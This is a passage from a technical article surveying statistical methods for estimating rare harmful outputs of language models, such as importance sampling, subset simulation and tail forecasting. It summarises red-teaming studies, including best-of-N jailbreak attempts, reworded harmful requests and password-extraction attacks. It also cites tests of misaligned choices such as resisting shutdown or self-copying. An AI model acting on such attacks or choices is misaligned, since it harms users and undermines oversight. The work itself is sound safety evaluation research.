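But replaying is still plain sampling, so it can't reliably find very rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They calculated that the search would have found any kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears ten times. A failure just below that rate could still happen almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. Williams and colleagues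 point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Importance sampling

Rare failures can come from rare prompts or from rare answers. A model might fail every time on a few unusual prompts. It might also fail once in thousands of attempts at an ordinary prompt, because it usually picks each token partly at random. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that the prompt makes the model produce a specified behavior. A deployment's failure rate is the average of these probabilities, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it.

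Importance sampling can handle either source of rarity. The analyst draws samples from a second distribution, q, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference from the original distribution, p. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the sample's weight. Suppose the only harmful answer to a prompt has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in an altered one. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, which is 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Plain sampling would need more than a million answers to be as precise.

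Real gains are much smaller because harmful answers take many forms. The altered model raises the probability of some much more than others, so the weights are uneven and a few samples can dominate the sum. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can, but a single estimate can be far off.

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work with a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave random tokens as prompts to small models with one to four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4 billion prompts per case, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost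 always have found no cases where the target token was the top prediction.

Importance sampling, using prompts that favored the target token, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and extends it into the tail, did worse but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it doesn't require finding an example of the failure. They describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Their experiments are still far from harmful behavior, since a developer worried about a single token could block it.

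Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers, using school math problems with interchangeable names and numbers. They found that failures cluster around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. Their method starts with random versions of a problem, notes which values appear in the failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision. It also revealed differences between models that were too small to see in ordinary accuracy scores. On one problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.025%, a 2.4-fold difference, though both were more than 99.9% accurate.

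The method needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. It also relies on a list of every value that can vary, which exists for a math template but not for ordinary conversation.

### Harmful answers after thousands of attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare answers instead of rare prompts. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, without any trick to get around the models' safety training. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table compares 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request with the usual test, a single answer made of the most probable token at each step.

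| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them beyond about 1,000 samples per request.

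Some of the harmful answers may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo-3-7B's result suggests that the judge does better than this, at least on that model's answers, because only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced a higher percentage. But an estimated probability near the judge's false-alarm rate could still come mostly from the judge's mistakes, which importance sampling doesn't remove.

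Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with fewer samples by altering each model to give harmful answers more often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the sample weights more uneven, so they searched for a setting that balanced the two. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 samples from the unaltered model while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest.

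These checks cover only probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000 and above, because the researchers left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. Even in that range, the sampled rates are imprecise, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and nothing in the study can confirm a number that small.

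Importance sampling can also produce an estimate that looks precise but is too low. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, and the altered model gives only the first kind often. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will probably contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will then leave out the probability of those answers.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead blend the altered model with the original in various proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises, so they fit a line to the blends that comply less than half the time and extend it to the unaltered model. They tested the method on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which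 ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method predicted this as well as plain sampling did while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling.

That result shows the method can sort requests, which is easier than estimating their probabilities accurately. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew from the fully altered model, without the tuning Angell and colleagues used to even out the weights. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

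### Rewording and unseen queries

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the most harmful rewording of one request raised the estimate from less than 1 in a million to 19%.

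Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked some of them by plain sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its most harmful rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, although not every rewording kept the exact meaning. For example, the rewording of a request about a dishonest refund left out the user's stated aim of tricking the shop.

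An elicitation probability for one wording thus reveals little about what happens when thousands of users phrase the same request in their own ways. Angell and colleagues therefore used many wordings to forecast the worst case among new queries. Let F(τ) be the share of tested queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

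1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of tested queries have an elicitation probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The researchers used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast results for the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

This was a fairly easy test because the random split put some wordings of almost every request in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were new phrasings of familiar requests. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst tested query, since F(τ) is 1 beyond that point and the predicted chance is zero. Forecasting worse queries requires extrapolating from the largest observed elicitation probabilities.

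### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are events of rising severity, each contained in the one before, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_{m−1})

Each factor can be around 0.1, which is easy to estimate, even when the product is tiny.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this method in a system they call RareTrap. It needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. The procedure has four steps:

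1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and score the severity of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe replies. The lowest score among them becomes the next threshold.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the new reply also reaches the threshold, until there are again 1,000 prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next threshold would reach the target, then count the share of the current set that meets the target.

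Severity here means the length or repetitiveness of the reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. Three intermediate thresholds each kept a tenth of the prompts, and about 30% of the final set reached the target, so the probability is about 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. This estimate took 3,700 queries, in which plain sampling would have found about one such reply.

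The intermediate thresholds give several points on the severity curve:

| Length of reply | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| at least 878 tokens | 0.1 |
| at least 1,719 tokens | 0.01 |
| at least 8,118 tokens | 0.001 |
| at least 20,000 tokens | 0.000335 |

These points don't lie on a single Pareto curve. A curve through the first two has an exponent α of about 3.4 and predicts a 20,000-token reply about twice in a million prompts, roughly 150 times less often than the estimate in the table. The thresholds come from one run and are noisy, but the gap is wide. The tail falls much more slowly between 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, as one would expect if a few prompts cause runaway replies unlike ordinary long ones. An analyst who fitted a tail to only the first 1,000 replies could easily have missed this slower decline.

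The probabilities hold only for RareTrap's prompts, which are random strings of 40 tokens. A second model supplies the tokens, and replacing it can change the results drastically. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the probability of a 20,000-token reply was 55% with one source of tokens and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of behavior in deployment. On one shared set of prompts, Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens every time, while Qwen3-14B did so about 0.4% of the time. The estimates agreed with plain sampling in the four cases the researchers checked, but the researchers don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

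Subset simulation also needs outputs of intermediate severity that lead up to the target. Model B from the first section has none, because its failures cost either $10 or $90,010. A judge that only labels outputs as harmful or harmless gives no intermediate scores either.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) builds on adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation that also multiplies conditional probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing. The method pauses a batch of unfinished answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal state. It then copies answers in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts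 the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For instance, an answer with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. Every token comes from the original model, and the estimate is right on average however the researchers form the groups, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

### Markov chain sampling

A Markov chain sampler takes an existing output and changes it repeatedly, each time starting from the latest version. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used one to sample from a tilted version of a model's output distribution:

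p_λ(x) = p(x) × e^(λs(x)) / Z

Here s(x) is the score of output x, λ sets how strongly the tilt favors high scores, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. At each step, the sampler cuts the current text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the length is fixed, the sampler always accepts the new text when its score is at least as high, and accepts it with probability e^(−λd) when its score is lower by d. With λ = 2, for example, it accepts a one-point drop about 14% of the time.

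Weighting each sample by Z × e^(−λs(x)) undoes the tilt. Z is unknown, but the researchers ran the sampler with many values of λ, including some that favored low scores, and added ordinary samples. The overlap between these sets let them estimate Z for each set and combine the samples into one curve covering both tails.

The test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. All the stories continued one fixed opening about a rhinoceros, and the score was a readability index that rises with longer words and sentences. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Its estimates in the far tail are still rough, since doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by almost their full value.

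Many of the texts with the highest scores were a syllable repeated dozens of times, which the index treats as an extremely long word. A sampler that searches for high scores will find whatever the formula rewards, so a search for the most harmful outputs could turn up text that the judge wrongly rates as very harmful. Dorman and colleagues also note that the method needs a score that changes gradually. If nearly every output scores zero for harm, the scores can't guide the sampler until it happens on a harmful output, so someone has to construct a smoother substitute.

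### From failure rates to severity

Converting elicitation probabilities into a failure rate requires knowing how often users send each prompt. Suppose a harmful request has an elicitation probability of 10% but makes up only 1 in 10 million queries, while ordinary requests each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and make up half of all queries. In a billion queries, the harmful request would cause 10 failures and the ordinary ones would cause 500. Most of Angell and colleagues' work concerns harmful requests. OpenAI knows what its users ask, but its simulation sampled their conversations uniformly. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. This would be importance sampling over real prompts, but they leave it to future work.

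Most of these studies reduce each output to a yes or no, so each estimate is the probability of exceeding one threshold. In the compound loss model, this improves the estimate of frequency, but even an exact failure rate would not show how severe failures are above the threshold. RareTrap and the TinyStories experiment measure more of the distribution, but for length, repetition and readability. Length at least has a ratio scale, since a reply of 20,000 tokens costs the provider about 20 times as much to generate as one of 1,000, but it does not measure harm to the reader.

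Importance sampling could produce a severity curve if a judge graded the harmful answers. For any severity t, the estimate would be

P(severity ≥ t) = (1/k) × Σ wᵢ, summed over the samples with severity of at least t

where wᵢ is the sample's weight p/q. Angell and colleagues' judge already gives five levels of score, which they merge into two. The difficulty is that a model altered to make harmful answers common doesn't necessarily make the worst ones common, so the top of the curve might depend on a handful of samples with uneven weights. Liu and colleagues make a related point in favor of their own method. Its samples remain usable when the definition of the rare event changes, whereas samples from a distribution tailored to one event may fail for another.

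In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.10 in tail shape between two models took about 31 million queries per model. A 10- to 20-fold reduction would cut this to between 1.6 and 3.1 million. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because unevenly weighted failures carry less information than the same number of ordinary ones.

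## Forecasting the worst case from a small evaluation to a large deployment

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will answer billions. Even if the evaluation samples the same population of prompts as deployment, it will probably be too small to include the riskiest ones. Angell and colleagues could forecast the chance of meeting a new query as risky as one they had tested, but not a riskier one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed forecasting the chance of riskier queries by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the evaluation.

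### A line through the ten highest scores

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or, if the failure is one specific sentence, by calculating its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival of each, meaning the share of all prompts that would score at least as high. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a survival of about 1/1,000, the next about 2/1,000, and so on.
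4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(survival) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to a survival of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The double logarithm turns a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a score that can be any real number. Probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.9 become scores of about −2.2, 0.4 and 2.3.

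A straight line in step 4 means that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ fixed at 0. Estimating ξ would take hundreds of exceedances. Fixing it avoids that requirement, but the forecast will be wrong if the tail has another shape. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by analogy with scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve with more training. The better evidence is how well the forecasts perform.

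Solving the line for p shows how risk grows from m test prompts to n deployment prompts:

−ln pₙ = (−ln pₘ) × (n/m)^(1/a)

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the line passes through its score, and the slope is −2. Then −ln pₘ is 9.21. For 100,000 prompts, n/m is 100, and 100^(−1/2) is 0.1, so −ln pₙ is 0.921 and pₙ is about 0.40. The evaluation would probably produce no failures, but the worst prompt in deployment would produce a failure in about two of every five answers.

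The forecast is sensitive to the slope. Even if the tail is perfectly exponential, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example, this gives slopes from −1.5 to −3 and forecasts from 0.65 down to 0.14.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models. For the misuse tests, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They usually measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, or with a keyword from it, because they could calculate this without sampling.

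The researchers also tested for misaligned actions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and then asked it multiple-choice questions with each prompt in place. One option in every question was a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, seeking power or copying itself elsewhere.

They forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each prompt once. The last can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful output, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

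The table compares the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. A typical error of 10 means that forecasts were ten times too high or too low, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Typical error | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 47 | 235 |
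| Share of prompts above a chosen keyword probability | 100–1,000 | up to 100,000 | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful sentence | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The large error in the first row matters less because many of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in 50 billion would change no decision. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the typical error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude. The small errors in the last row aren't especially impressive, since a probability already near 0.5 can only about double.

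Underestimating the highest misuse probability is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Much of the error comes from which prompts the evaluation happens to include. When the researchers averaged their forecasts over many random evaluation sets, the typical error for the share of risky prompts fell from a factor of about 6 to 2.4, but a developer with a single small evaluation can't average this way.

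The most realistic test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the relevant keyword anywhere. With 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts and up to 10,000 deployment prompts, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above it in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

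That test required 100 to 500 answers per prompt, and even 500 answers usually can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling and abandoning prompts early if they are unlikely to reach the top ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes using its estimates of elicitation probability as inputs to this forecast.

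The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, twice the distance they tested on that plot, and the forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows with distance.

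### Repeated attempts at the same request

Risk can also grow when users repeat the same request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast what share of a fixed set of harmful requests would succeed at least once in N attempts. They used 159 requests, three automated ways of disguising them, two target models and two judges.

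The obvious calculation estimates each request's success rate from n attempts and treats the estimate as exact. A request that failed all 100 attempts then gets an estimate of zero, which implies that it will never succeed. By the rule of three, however, its true rate could be as high as 3%, which would make at least one success in 1,000 attempts almost certain.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of successes in n attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which they fit to the observed counts. When n and N are large enough, the fit implies a simple rule for the requests that have resisted every attempt so far:

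share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^r

Here r is one of the two fitted parameters of the beta distribution, and a smaller r means more requests with success rates near zero. If 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and r is 0.4, about 16% of all requests will still not have succeeded after 1,000.

This rule's forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious calculation. In one test, an attack that randomly changed letters in requests to GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 93% of requests within 1,000 attempts. The forecast was 89% with this rule and 77% with the obvious calculation. The attack was less effective than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request can rank attacks in the wrong order.

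The two methods extrapolate to opposite ends of the distribution. Jones and colleagues forecast how vulnerable the worst of many new prompts will be, while Feng and colleagues forecast how many attempts the most resistant requests in a known set will take to succeed. The beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed, which would be wrong if the model never answers some of them. A test with 1,000 attempts gives little evidence about whether such requests exist. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters describe only the requests they chose, and that a different set could change the whole forecast.

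### What a severity forecast would need

Like most estimates of rare outputs, both methods record only whether each answer is a failure, so they can estimate how often failures occur but not how severe they are. In Jones and colleagues' forecast, the most extreme prompts are those most likely to elicit a failure, regardless of how harmful it is. A prompt that produces an insult nine times in ten ranks far above one that produces a fatal drug dose once in a thousand.

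A severity forecast would need a graded harm score in place of p. The average loss from each prompt's answers would mix frequency and severity again. An analyst could instead collect failures, score the harm from each, and fit the line to the highest scores.

The kind of tail would again depend on the scale of the score. A straight line means a Pareto tail if the score is the logarithm of the loss, but an exponential tail if the score is the loss itself. A rubric with a top score would suit neither, because the worst failures would all get that score and leave no trend to extend.

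### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why the forecasts miss. They define the error as the forecast score minus the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, so a positive error is an overprediction. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others, it has three parts:

error ≈ rank term + curvature term − missing-kind term

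The rank term comes from treating the test scores as if their rarity were known. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a survival of about 1/1,000, but by luck the evaluation may contain a prompt that is really one in 300 or one in 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, the top score is on average rarer than its assigned position, so the line tends to climb too fast. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the resulting bias for a perfectly exponential tail and a line through ten scores:

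| Deployment size relative to evaluation | Average overprediction |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.79 |
| 100 times | 1.53 |
| 1,000 times | 2.26 |

The unit is the amount by which the highest score typically rises when the number of prompts grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the true slope is −2, the unit is half a point of ψ. The average bias in the earlier example is therefore 0.76 points, and subtracting it lowers the forecast from 0.40 to 0.14. Consistent with this calculation, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, and the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation. Assigning slightly different survival values to the test scores can remove the average bias but not the random error.

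The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because the true scores fall below the line, and too low if the tail is heavier.

The missing-kind term appears when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the evaluation happened to lack. It can only lower the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

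Forecasts usually overpredict the worst case, but not dependably enough to provide a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts marked as toxic in the metadata of WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

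In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment was only about eight times as large as the evaluation. Either a heavier tail or a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation would produce this pattern.

The direction of the error also depends on the score. An earlier version of the paper forecast reply length and toxicity in WildChat from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, and the forecasts were too high for both. The paper attributes this to scores levelling off near an upper limit, which a straight-line forecast doesn't account for. An offensive first word is also a mild failure, so the WildChat results don't establish whether a forecast of serious harm would be too high or too low.

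### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can meet that goal without becoming safer. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore discards the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

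They tested it on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with instructions to keep a password secret. Most user prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were attacks optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimized attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three. Their training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction that left the model unchanged each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely.

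In another experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps. The risk score was the agent's regret, or how far its result fell short of the best possible one, which is closer to a measure of severity than an elicitation probability is. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform better. Adding the statistical correction raised these factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for the performance training.

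The results on real prompts were more modest. In the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models' ordinary replies broke down. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, with improvements in 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first word fragment of a reply, so the model could have leaked the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The password appeared in 388 of them before training and in none afterward.

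Their method needs deployment-sized sets of training prompts that include the rare, risky kind. They tested it on new passwords, grids and prompts, but only of the kinds they had trained on. The method could help a developer who must make many forecasts about known kinds of failure from small samples, but it doesn't address kinds that nobody has thought to include.

### Kinds of failure missing from the evaluation

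Suppose two models have identical scores on every test prompt, but one fails badly on a kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. Any method that uses only the test scores must give both models the same forecast, so it will be wrong about at least one. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution or using more than ten scores can't solve this, because the data contain no information about the missing kind of prompt. A sample can mislead even when the analyst knows what it leaves out. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict severe errors on hard ones, and the predictions were too low for 17 of 21 models.

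The chance of missing a kind of prompt that later appears is easy to calculate if its frequency is known. If it makes up a share ε of all prompts, then the chance that m test prompts contain none and n deployment prompts contain at least one is about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε))

If a kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from 1,000 test prompts but appear among 100,000 prompts in deployment. Calculating this chance requires the kind's share of prompts, ε, which nobody knows for a kind that has never come up.

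**Sampling prompts more broadly** leaves fewer kinds of prompt out of the evaluation. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluations from past usage or a small public trial, and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive during deployment. Even a random sample of a million prompts can miss a kind that would appear thousands of times in a billion.

Past prompts may also differ from future ones, because attackers adapt and people find new uses for better models. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test set from only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment from the others, and the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. The forecast can therefore still be badly wrong when the evaluation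 resembles deployment on average.

**Deliberate search** can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach. Testers write or optimize prompts to make the model fail, or train the model to reveal its capabilities. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. A search also doesn't measure how often the failures it finds would occur. Eshra and colleagues designed RareTrap to track probability while searching, but that probability applies to the artificial prompts it draws from. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many of the most serious failures may be dangerous even in a test.

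A developer can sometimes bound the number of future failures by combining a search for failures with usage records. Suppose testers discover a kind of prompt that makes the model fail half the time, and a random sample of a million past prompts contains none like it. By the rule of three, such prompts probably make up no more than 3 in a million, so a billion future prompts would cause at most about 1,500 of these failures. The bound assumes that future users behave like past ones and that the developer can recognize such prompts in the records.

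**Explicit scenarios** can cover failures for which there are no data. Banks and insurers use them for losses missing from their own records. For a pharmacy chatbot, the scenario might be a software update that makes it confuse milligrams with micrograms. Analysts would estimate how likely this is in a year, how many patients would receive a wrong dose before anyone noticed, how many would take it, and what the harm would cost.

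Unlike a forecast of elicitation probabilities, a scenario includes severity from the start, but its numbers rest mostly on judgment. If experts put the loss at $50 million and its yearly probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected cost is between $5,000 and $500,000 a year. That range is too wide to set a precise premium, but a developer can still use it to judge whether an extra check on doses is worth buying at a known price.

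## Combining frequency and severity when failures are correlated

After estimating how often a model fails and how severe the failures are, a developer can use both estimates to simulate many years of random losses. The annual totals form a distribution of total loss, and sorting them gives its quantiles.

Bank regulators and insurers often look at the 99.9% quantile, the total that a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, recommends simulating at least 100,000 years to estimate it. With 100,000 years, about 100 totals will exceed the quantile, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly the 120th largest total to the 80th.

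Suppose a model averages 1,000 failures a year, with a Poisson count, and every failure costs at least $1,000. The losses follow a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (1,000 / x)^α

With α = 1.5, the average loss is $3,000 and the expected annual total is $3 million. The 99.9% quantile of the annual total is about $13 million, and an estimate from 100,000 simulated years would fall roughly between $12 million and $15 million.

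Methods that divide losses into small steps and calculate the probabilities directly are faster than simulation. Shevchenko estimates that simulation would need several days to match the five-digit accuracy these methods reach much sooner. But simulation can easily include dependence between losses, which is difficult with the faster methods.

### When one loss dominates the year

For heavy-tailed losses, a short formula gives nearly the same answer. An extremely bad year usually contains one enormous loss, not an unusual number of fairly large ones. In mathematical terms, the total and the largest single loss have tails of the same order, as *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) explains. The chance that the year's total exceeds a very high amount z is therefore close to the chance that a single loss does, which is about λ × P(X > z), where λ is the expected number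 of failures. Setting this equal to 1 − q gives

q-quantile of the total ≈ severity quantile at 1 − (1 − q)/λ

*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) credits this single-loss approximation to Böcker and Klüppelberg. In the example, (1 − q)/λ is 0.001/1,000, so the worst year in a thousand costs about as much as the worst failure in a million. For the Pareto distribution, that failure costs $1,000 × 1,000,000^(1/α).

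The formula leaves out the year's other losses. If the mean is finite, adding the expected annual total corrects most of the error:

| α | Single-loss approximation | Expected annual total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $285 million | $11 million | $296 million |
| 1.2 | $100 million | $6 million | $106 million |
| 1.5 | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| 1.8 | $2.2 million | $2.3 million | $4.4 million |

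At α = 1.8, the uncorrected formula puts the worst year in a thousand slightly below an average year. Shevchenko found a similar problem with 100 lognormal losses a year. The formula approached the exact answer at high quantiles when the losses were widely spread, but was very inaccurate when they were less spread out.

The correction is inaccurate near α = 1, because the expected total becomes infinite there. At α = 1.001, adding the correction nearly doubles the estimate, from $986 million to about $2 billion, although the true quantile is close to $1 billion. Opdyke (2016), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, interpolates across this region to avoid the bias.

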